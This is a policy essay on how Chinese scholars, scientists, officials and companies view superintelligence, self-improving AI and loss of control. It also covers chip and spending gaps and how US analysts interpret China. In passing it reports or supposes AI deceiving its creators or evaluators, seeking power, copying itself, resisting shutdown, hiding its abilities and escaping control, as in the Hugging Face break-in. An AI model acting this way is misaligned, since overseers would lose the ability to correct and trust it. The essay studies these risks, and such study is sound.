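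If Yang is right, regulators can't simply extend laws written for tools to cover superintelligence. A regulator can recall a faulty car, but recalling an agent that resisted would be much harder. Yang's argument directly contradicts Wen Ping, who wrote in a July 2026 commentary in *Qiushi* that AI remains an extension of human intellect however complex it becomes. Yang has not shown, though, that the path to superintelligence is itself discontinuous. AI systems could improve by small steps until people could no longer treat them as tools. Regulators would then want to know when that change occurs, but Yang, who calls the article speculative, doesn't try to tell them.

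Yang's remedies are less persuasive than the diagnosis. Drawing on the Danish philosopher Kierkegaard, Yang suggests that people might have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. A 2026 report from Fudan University is more practical and proposes an ethical contract between people and machines. Software would monitor friction between the two sides and suspend disputed actions until people had discussed them. But a contract between people usually works because each side can punish the other for breaking it, and people might have no way to punish a superintelligence. In a recommendation published by Fudan University (2026), Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, praised Yang's book on the subject but warned that every strategy for dealing with superintelligence "may prove ineffective".

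#### Chernobyl as a model

*From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) starts from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and published the paper in the journal *China Soft Science*. The paper does not represent the School's position.

Weng treats Chernobyl as a case of modern technology endangering modern life, and thinks AI could do the same. AI systems can act in a fraction of a second, so a small error may set off a chain of events before anyone can step in. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether the data, the engineers or the user caused the disaster, and finding out would not undo it. Weng therefore wants designers to assume the worst case will happen, however unlikely it seems. In the paper, the worst case is an AI system that escapes human control and keeps getting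 more dangerous.

The proposed safeguards are unusually drastic for Chinese policy research. Critical AI systems would have physical cut-offs that work independently of their software, like a circuit breaker. Cities would keep simple offline systems to maintain water and power. Developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme failures, and any model that could write its own code would undergo a monthly audit. A region that detected an extreme danger could force similar systems worldwide to suspend certain functions until they passed a safety assessment. Weng also suggests keeping a group of people entirely away from AI, like the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, so that no AI could learn how they think.

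Weng presumably wants a worldwide freeze because copies of a model, unlike Chernobyl's reactor, can run in many countries at once. A cut-off would suit a power grid or a known data centre. Governments would find it very hard to agree on a worldwide freeze, because a Chinese alarm could disable software in American hospitals, or an American one in Chinese hospitals, and each government would suspect the other of inventing emergencies. Weng names no body that could check whether an alarm was genuine.

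#### A Marxist limit

Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more confident. In a 2026 article translated by Cowhig, Wang argues that human thought comes from social life and practical activity over history, while AI has no society, practice, history or self-awareness. In Wang's view, AI can therefore "greatly surpass" human thought in many activities, but completely replacing human thought will be difficult, partly because it keeps developing too. Wang concludes that since humanity can create AI, it will surely be able to control it.

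The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can lose control of what they create, as they did with the reactor at Chernobyl. Wang also concedes that AI may greatly surpass people, which is what worries Zeng, and a system without a history or a social life could still disable a power grid. The argument is better as an account of what machines lack, but the embodied route challenges even that. An AI system that learned for years by working among people in Wuhan would have at least some of the practical experience that Wang says only people have.

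### What Chinese scientists have signed

In May 2023, three Chinese researchers were among more than 370 people who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. The statement did not call for a halt to AI development. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names the three as Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, the last two of Tsinghua.

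In a statement on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted it to stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The proposed ban has no end date and does not cover other kinds of AI.

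Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the open letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists a "Peng Zhang" among AI company executives, without naming the company. This may be the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who has the same name and had signed an earlier safety statement. China Daily's editors mentioned the letter in their introduction to Zeng's interview but did not say whether he had signed it.

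More Chinese scientists have signed the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and two Western scientists founded in 2023. The table lists the main requests and some of the Chinese signatories.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance, with a third of AI research spending going to safety | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng |
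| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself without people, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees for advanced AI, and research on verifying them | Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
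| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety checks by developers, and red lines that an international body would help verify | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wei Kai (a state research academy) |
| London, 2026 | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the figure of a third, and the lists of names for the first four meetings come from IDAIS. The Beijing statement comes closest to addressing an intelligence explosion, because a ban on self-improving AI would block the loop that might cause one. In a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice signatories wrote that AI surpassing human intelligence was likely within decades and that loss of control could be catastrophic for all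 of humanity.

The London declaration is narrower. Its signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now. They mentioned loss of control as one of the wider challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Governments may find this narrower warning easier to accept, since Beijing and Washington already fear hackers.

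People who sign these statements commit only themselves. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed the Beijing text while working for companies that build large models, but nothing in it obliged those companies to change their research. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped host, but the published list of signatories includes two of his researchers and omits him.

### Whose ideas reach official texts?

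Several of the scientists who warn of catastrophe have unusually good access to the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua is an important outside adviser to the State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment describes both, along with Yao, as key figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Zeng is also one of its leaders. After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS, which organised the dialogues, reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been politeness.

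Some of the scientists' concerns later appeared in official documents. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories named self-copying and power-seeking as red lines, and that September the standards committee TC260 included both in the loss-of-control scenario of its first framework. The 2026 edition discusses models that deceive their evaluators, a subject the Shanghai statement had covered a year earlier. The scientists were not necessarily the source, since Western researchers had written about all these dangers for years and TC260 took its examples of deception from industry reports. The scientists may have helped mainly by making these dangers respectable to discuss.

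The evidence of influence is clearer for scholars who offered the state new capabilities. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice science minister, has said that the "hybrid enhanced intelligence" in the 2017 national AI plan came from academics' ideas about joining brains and machines. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included realistic simulations with many interacting agents in its guide to AGI projects. Hannas and colleagues read this as state backing for the social simulator. In the same guide, the foundation asked for systems that learn by acting in complex physical environments, which is close to Zhu's programme. The Five-Year Plan then listed embodied AI among China's future industries.

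Officials have adopted the scientists' descriptions of danger much more readily than their proposed remedies. The main plans, speeches and frameworks contain no prohibition on superintelligence and no fixed share of research spending for safety. TC260 calls for research towards agreed principles on catastrophic risks, but not for red lines that inspectors could verify. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity", which is closer to Wang's view than to Yang's.

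### What surveys show

No sound survey of what Chinese researchers or the Chinese public think about superintelligence appears to exist. The nearest substitute is a poll of elite students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Of these students, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and only 7.5% disagreed. Many of them may go on to run laboratories or ministries, but they are not a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers or the public. The question was also about AI in general, and a student could expect great benefits from medical AI and still want to ban superintelligence, as some of the scientists who signed the October 2025 statement do.

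International polls have the same limitation. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The article warns against taking this optimism at face value in a country where many people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. People who fear being left behind may embrace AI as eagerly as people who like it.

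The lack of data on Chinese opinion of superintelligence would be a practical problem for the prohibition that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed, which is supposed to last until there is strong public support for lifting it. In an American poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. To measure public support in China, pollsters would have to define superintelligence, survey a representative sample and persuade people that they could answer freely.

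## Chinese companies' statements, compared with their computing power and spending

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has named superintelligence as its goal. Their executives control large budgets, so outsiders can compare the executives' statements with what the companies buy, build and publish. The comparison is rough because companies disclose little about how they use their chips, and because the fullest account of any founder's views is a leaked transcript that he has not confirmed.

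### Alibaba's roadmap

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba CEO Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu) spoke at the company's annual cloud computing conference in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". In the English transcript, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu says the purpose of AGI is to free people from 80% of routine work. He says ASI would go beyond human cognition and keep improving itself, and might solve problems in medicine, energy and interstellar travel. He expects AI to reach ASI in three stages.

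| Stage | What AI does | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learns from the digitised record of human knowledge, and begins to converse and reason | Learning to use tools, such as other software |
| Autonomous action (the present stage) | Breaks down goals that people set and carries them out | Better programming ability, and wider contact with the real world |
| Self-iteration | Improves itself until it surpasses people | Raw data from the physical world, and self-learning |

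Wu used the example of a carmaker to explain why AI needs raw data. The company's chief executive plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings, and an AI system given only the surveys has the same second-hand information. Wu argued that if the system had all the data from the cars themselves, it could design a far better car than the human team.

Wu used "self-learning" to mean two things in the speech. One is a model adjusting itself after every interaction, which might only produce a better customer service agent. The other is a model building its own training infrastructure and redesigning its own architecture, which is recursive self-improvement and could start an intelligence explosion. Wu gave no date for either.

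Wu said Alibaba was carrying out a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI infrastructure and intended to add to it. He expected the company's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

The speech also promoted Alibaba's cloud business. Wu predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems and run on "super AI clouds", and that the world might have only five or six such clouds. Alibaba sells cloud computing and would expect to own one. Irene Zhang, an editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told NBC News that this vision of ASI was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment agreed, saying that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Alibaba's share price rose sharply after the speech.

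Alibaba had already committed the 380 billion yuan before Wu spoke, according to zhangxinyue (2025) of the Chinese business site TMTPost. A company that expected only more demand for chatbots would have needed the same data centres, so the investment alone does not show that Alibaba was preparing for superintelligence. When Wu repeated the three stages at a conference in Wuzhen that November, he again linked them to the infrastructure that Alibaba sells (zhangxinyue, 2025).

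Wu's commercial motive makes his speech weak evidence of what he believes, but it does not show that he believes something else, since a chief executive who expected superintelligence would also want to sell the computing power for it. Alibaba could have advertised its cloud without mentioning ASI, as its Chinese competitors did. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, called the speech a remarkable departure from the industry's usual caution. Wu asked how people would coexist with ASI and said he was optimistic, but he did not discuss losing control of a system that could redesign itself.

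### DeepSeek's leaked plan

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, apparently told investors at a four-hour meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek was the first customer for its own models. The evidence is a transcript that began circulating online in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* contains selected answers in English and says that Liang has not confirmed the recording. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it either.

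The transcript is probably genuine in outline, though the available reports don't confirm its exact wording. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors AGI research would come before commercialisation. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported that the state-owned outlet Yicai attributed the leaked remarks to him. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that DeepSeek also suspended a second funding round, partly because the online reports frustrated Liang.

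In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek wants each model to help its researchers build the next one sooner, which he calls "the fastest route to AGI". So far, AI does this only alongside people. He thinks it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, and admits that nobody has found a method that works.

One investor treated continual learning as another name for "recursive improvement", but a system could have either without the other. An AI office assistant could learn a company's filing system day by day and still be useless at AI research, while a research model could design a better successor even if it retained nothing between tasks. Liang connects the two by arguing that continual learning would greatly speed up DeepSeek's own research.

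Liang expects progress to be non-linear because AI will accelerate AI research, but he sees "no critical point" at which AGI suddenly arrives. He also sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do. In these answers he talks about AGI and does not use the word "superintelligence". But he thinks AI can go beyond what people know, and gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that played a move no human had ever seen.

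DeepSeek's actions match this plan more closely than Alibaba's match the one Wu described. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company once considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, and it tries to let researchers spend half their time on projects they choose. But Liang says half of its core researchers are labelling training data because DeepSeek can't afford to buy enough of it. If technical progress stopped, the company would support itself by selling access to its models.

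ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Founders seldom volunteer reasons not to invest, so Liang may have worries he didn't mention. But the investors heard a plan for AI that speeds up its own development, and evidently none of them asked how DeepSeek would keep it under control.

Liang told the investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". But a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, invested in the first funding round, which raised $7 billion according to Fan and Li. The state therefore has a financial interest in a company whose stated aim is AGI. The fund may share that aim, or it may only want a return and a strong domestic supplier.

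### Self-improvement at Zhipu and Tencent

On 11 July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), told employees in a letter that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High" plan. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Tang wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

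The safety priority includes mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the processes inside a model produce its answers. Mint reports that Tang promised billions of dollars for this kind of work. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give a total of $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. Even $2 billion spread over two years, or $1 billion a year, would exceed that. A budget, a team or a series of published results would make the promise more credible.

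Zhipu also had investors to consider. According to a report on the investment platform Webull, the letter coincided with a new round of financing and the end of restrictions on some shareholders selling their shares. The founder of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had sent staff an "All in" letter about AGI the day before, in the same circumstances.

Still, Chinese developers had begun to discuss self-improvement well before these letters. Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). Luo said there was already an "actionable path" to it. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention.

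Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, is more restrained. Yao left OpenAI for Tencent and wants to build a long-term organisation in China to pursue AGI, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions*. Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'* reports that Yao called AI "a long-term game" when critics said Tencent had been slow. In an interview translated in Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*, Yao stressed choosing the right problems and building AI into products.

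The bolder claims about recursive self-improvement come from Tencent's product announcements. In July the company released Hyra-1.0, a research agent designed for recursive self-improvement, according to 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In August it released a preview of its Hy4 model, which had worked on its own development. wallstreet-online's *Tencent lässt diese KI los* describes how the model proposed training methods, ran experiments and revised its proposals based on the results. It also found bottlenecks in the software it ran on, combined some computing operations and sped up communication between parts of the system. Total throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, rose by 31.8%.

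That gain is roughly equivalent to getting a third more chips. It becomes recursive only if the improved system then finds the next improvement. If four successive models each raised throughput by 31.8%, the same hardware would do about three times as much work. But engineers usually find the easiest savings first, so later gains might be much smaller. In November Tencent acknowledged that the finished Hy4 still trailed the best closed models in self-improvement, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*.

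Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post spread widely in September, is an expert in the kind of work that Hy4 did on itself. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run quickly, and expects to become a "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents that write the kernels instead. In ChinaTalk's translation, he writes that even sabotaging model training would achieve nothing because rivals would carry on, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

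An engineer who dreaded superintelligence and had no orders from Beijing could still reason this way. This reasoning also explains why a slowdown by one company would not persuade Liu to stop. A binding slowdown for every company might, though it could conflict with his wish for the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

### Chips, money and models

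#### Computing power

All these plans need advanced chips, and Chinese companies have far fewer than their American rivals. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that China had about 15% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had identified, and the United States about 75%. The count covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. Lin Junyang of Alibaba told a January 2026 panel that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

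A national share can mislead because Chinese companies also train outside China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they still train frontier models largely on international chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, which they use through offshore partners. A count by location would assign those chips to another country, and it would also miss some of the chips inside China. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 processors, and that DeepSeek needed them less than its competitors did because it could get "some noncompliant chips".

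Chip counts also don't reflect quality. Chinese practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. The counts don't show how companies use their chips either. For example, a company with 100,000 chips that needs 80,000 to answer users' questions may have less left for research than a company with 30,000 chips and few users. Lin said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, whereas American laboratories put a great deal into the next generation of models.

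#### Capital spending

Alibaba's 380 billion yuan comes to about $18 billion a year. Wu said in the same speech that the world had invested more than $400 billion in AI over the previous year, so Alibaba's yearly spending would be between 4% and 5% of that. One of the investors who questioned Liang said the global leaders were spending around $100 billion each.

Tencent is catching up. Its capital spending rose 176% in a year, to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion), The News International reported. That figure probably covers a single quarter, because the increase implies spending of about 19 billion yuan a year earlier, which is what Tencent spent in the second quarter of 2025. At that rate Tencent would spend about $32 billion in a year, roughly a third of the investor's figure for a global leader.

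These sums are better evidence of capacity than of ambition. A company that rents chips abroad usually records the rent as an operating cost, so the offshore computing that Asia Society describes may not appear in capital spending. A low figure may also mean that a company couldn't buy the chips it wanted, because American export controls keep the best ones out of China. Most of the equipment can also serve several purposes. Alibaba could train a self-improving model next year on the servers it rents to a supermarket chain today, and its accounts would look the same.

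#### The gap in months

Chinese engineers gave the Wall Street Journal a vague estimate of the gap, "months or more". Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, allows a more specific estimate. Anthropic opened it to the public on 9 June 2026, according to Chow, and Mint reports that Zhipu said in August it had matched the model. That would put the gap in this one ability at about two months, measured from public release.

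The gap would be longer if measured from the day Anthropic's own staff began using the model. That date matters more for self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model for research before selling it. The gap also differs between abilities. Tencent found that Hy4 beat recent Zhipu and DeepSeek models on every task it compared, but trailed the best closed models in research-level mathematics, long programming projects and self-improvement, which are the abilities an AI researcher needs most. A company could therefore match American office assistants within weeks while remaining far from automating its own laboratory.

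It is also easier to follow than to lead, because a laboratory that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments its inventor ran. US officials accuse Chinese laboratories of a further shortcut, distillation. Yao told the January panel that Chinese companies tend to avoid risky new approaches. If he is right, a gap of a few months could persist for years and would not mean that a Chinese company was about to overtake. Nor does being behind show that Chinese companies are indifferent to AGI, since they may want to reach it first as much as the leader does.

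#### Safety evaluations

Companies that expected to lose control of their systems would presumably test for it, but Chinese companies publish less about such tests than the scale of their plans would suggest. Tencent has begun to say more. In November 2026 Yao warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which might speed up drug discovery but also help someone make bioweapons or start a pandemic. Tencent said that Hy4 was well below high-risk levels in biology and promised to release the model's weights with a system card describing its safety tests, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). Large Chinese technology companies also backed a separate report that warned about AI's growing ability to design pathogens.

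Tencent removed hacking skills such as exploit development from Hy4's training, which may help as long as people use the model as released. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing abilities back in, and Tencent can't recall the copies. Tests for hacking and biology measure what a person might do with the model, but they provide little evidence about whether the model itself would resist a shutdown or hide its abilities while helping to build its successor.

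Chinese companies may test their models without publishing the results. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as Americans, and that people at US laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted by Thompson, says Chinese laboratories think they can rely on the Americans to work out alignment and security first. This would save money, but it would work only if the Americans solved those problems, published the solutions and used models similar enough to Chinese ones for the solutions to work on both.

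### Why independent safety research has so little money

In the United States and Britain, charities pay many researchers to question whether AI companies' systems are safe. ChinaTalk writes that independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money". Graduates in Beijing who worry about AI can apply for an underfunded doctoral programme or one of a handful of jobs. Otherwise, they have to work on the subject in their spare time.

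A shortage of rich people does not explain this. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion in total, and 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion. American billionaires have nearly four times as much wealth, but American charities received about 27 times as much in donations in 2023 ($557 billion against $21 billion). Companies gave 77% of the Chinese money, whereas individuals gave most of the American money. A company that depends on official goodwill is unlikely to fund research that might embarrass a regulator or another technology company.

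China's Charity Law of 2016 steers donors towards uncontroversial causes. It requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but did not want donors to set a political agenda. Health and education together received 62% of donations in 2023. Donors can support scientific research, which received about 10%, but an institute that campaigned for limits on Chinese AI companies would be much harder to register and fund.

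Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. The Overseas NGO Law, also passed in 2016, requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad, but came to get that share from within China in the years after the law. An American foundation that wanted to fund a hundred safety researchers in Shanghai would need official consent, even if Chinese leaders agreed with the research.

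That leaves safety work mostly to the state. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, the committee behind China's safety framework. But the laboratory builds its own models too, so safety research competes with model development for staff and chips. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a network of people employed elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own.

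State funding can support excellent research, some of which ChinaTalk considers very valuable. But state funding is less suited to ideas that officials don't yet take seriously, which until recently included much of AI safety. It also leaves few people free to check the companies. If Zhipu announced that its self-training system was safe, a state laboratory might test it, but China has hardly any independent organisations that could publish an unwelcome result.

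### AGI, superintelligence or catching up?

Of the companies discussed here, only Alibaba has declared superintelligence its goal, but its spending would make just as much sense if it only wanted to sell cloud services. DeepSeek has the best claim to be aiming at AGI, because it has neglected profitable products to do research. Zhipu has announced a similar choice, but by December 2026 its two-year plan had run for less than five months, too short a time to see whether it would give up revenue to follow the plan.

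Tencent looks most like it is trying to match competitors' products. Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) described Hy4 as a model for productivity tasks, released less than two months after its predecessor amid fierce domestic competition. Tencent builds its models closely with its office and programming software, though Yao's hope of an AGI organisation may be sincere.

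Most of these companies aim to match American products now and to build AGI in the long term. The two aims require much of the same work. Liang, for example, wants DeepSeek to concentrate on a coding agent, which customers will pay for and which can also help write the next model. Chorzempa thinks that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, and that they see themselves as fast followers. These claims are compatible, because if American companies build systems that improve themselves, Chinese companies will probably try to copy them, including companies whose executives have never mentioned superintelligence.

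## How US analysts read the evidence

American specialists have drawn four main claims from this record: that China cares about applications rather than AGI, that it has its own reasons to fear AI, that its safety policy protects more than the Party, and that it will clamp down on its own companies once something alarms it. The claims overlap, and an analyst can hold several. They matter to an argument about AI safety that Thompson often hears: the United States must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. The last step is a claim about China, but many people in the industry who defend American strategy on such grounds first tell Thompson that they aren't China experts.

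### Applications or AGI?

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, gave one of the clearest statements of the applications view in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* in October 2025. He asked whether Americans were "racing toward the wrong finish line". China had about 2 million industrial robots and installed some 295,000 more in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. Froman accepted that China was also improving its large language models, but thought it was more interested in putting AI into the physical economy.

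Froman writes that the 14th Five-Year Plan calls for AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But that plan ended in 2025, and the percentages match the AI+ targets, which count smart terminals and AI agents, not factories. Froman also defines AGI as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power, which is close to what others call superintelligence. A Chinese company trying to match human abilities might not be pursuing AGI by his definition.

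Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) makes an economic case for the same view. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. The paper argues that when good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best, and that Chinese companies were deploying "good enough" AI while Americans chased an "elusive AGI finish line".

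*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and agentic tasks. A country that wanted only factory software would have little use for such systems. But they don't prove an ambition to build AGI, because customers pay for coding assistants whether or not the developer has that ambition.

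In 2025, Helen Toner of CSET told NBC News that commentators who said China was "focusing solely on applications" were wrong, and that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had been interested in AGI and superintelligence "for a long time". The Beijing city government's support for an AGI institute is one example, and a few such examples are enough to refute "solely". Toner added that the interest was mainly among smaller startups such as DeepSeek, so she was not saying that the leadership had chosen AGI as its goal.

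In Thompson's interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are "more AGI/RSI-pilled than most people believe". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and "pilled" is slang for convinced of an idea. He noted that DeepSeek names AGI as its goal and Moonshot names "AGI and globalization", and that other laboratories talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash self-improvement.

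Those are statements, some of them to investors, and ambitions are easy to announce. The companies' actions support Chorzempa better. DeepSeek neglected consumer products that could have earned money, and Tencent used its Hy4 model to speed up the software that the model ran on. According to Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, has also argued that China is further along in AI self-improvement than many Westerners realise.

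Qian also gives a reason for caution in the December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, which argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities. A laboratory can sincerely want to build a self-improving system but lack the chips to do it. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people in Washington keep saying China is about to catch up.

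Much of the disagreement arises because analysts use "China" to mean different things. Froman's account fits the State Council, whose numerical AI targets measure adoption, while Chorzempa's fits several laboratories. Neither account depends on the Jamestown Foundation's stronger claim that the Party has made AGI a top priority. Thompson reports that experts used to insist that neither China's government nor its laboratories were devoting significant money and computing power to AGI, but that they have become less certain, partly because of the leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder. The transcript gave them good reason to revise their judgement of DeepSeek, but much less reason to revise their judgement of Xi.

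### Different fears

In a September 2026 New York Times article, Chan complains that AI safety specialists too often assume that China shares their worries. Unlike Sam Altman in 2015, Chinese leaders and company founders do not call superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Chan's main explanation is that Chinese companies expect any takeoff to be far off, so they see no imminent crisis that would justify slowing down. They are also behind, and a slowdown would make it harder to catch up.

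Chan found "limited signs" of change on two dangers. The first is cyberattacks. Many Chinese users downloaded OpenClaw, a tool that automates tasks on a computer, and officials soon warned that it could leak data. Anthropic's Mythos followed, and an American security company also used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, a messaging platform with 1.4 billion monthly users. The second danger is AI that operates beyond human control, which Chinese state media covered widely after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

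The generalisation about founders has exceptions. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, for example, signed the 2024 Beijing statement against AI that improves itself without human involvement, although signing a list of red lines is milder than calling AI humanity's greatest threat. Chan wrote two months before *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival, but *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, so Chan's judgement that existential risk is not central to Chinese policy still looks right.

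Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, supports the explanation based on timing. In remarks that Thorbecke quotes, Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". In the German-language article *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Liza Lin (2026) reports a different attitude among Chinese developers, who dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy and want to overtake the United States.

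Both attitudes lead to faster development now, but different things would change them. If Chinese developers are calm because their models are weaker, they should become more worried as the gap closes. If they are calm because they distrust the Americans, better models won't change their minds, though a frightening accident at a Chinese laboratory might.

#### Two guiding stories

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the two countries interpret the same events through different stories. In the United States, he told Thompson, AGI has "always been the anchor", and people ask whether each safety incident or solved mathematics problem means that AGI is close. Xi sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries. Sheehan says China assesses new evidence "without the conclusion in mind", but adds that the Americans who already have a conclusion may be right.

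For example, an American who expects an intelligence explosion may see the Hugging Face break-in as an early case of machines escaping human control. An official responsible for AI+ may see it as the result of a defective product and ask for tighter permissions and a reliable off switch. That response could be sensible and still not account for the possibility that the next system will be much harder to switch off.

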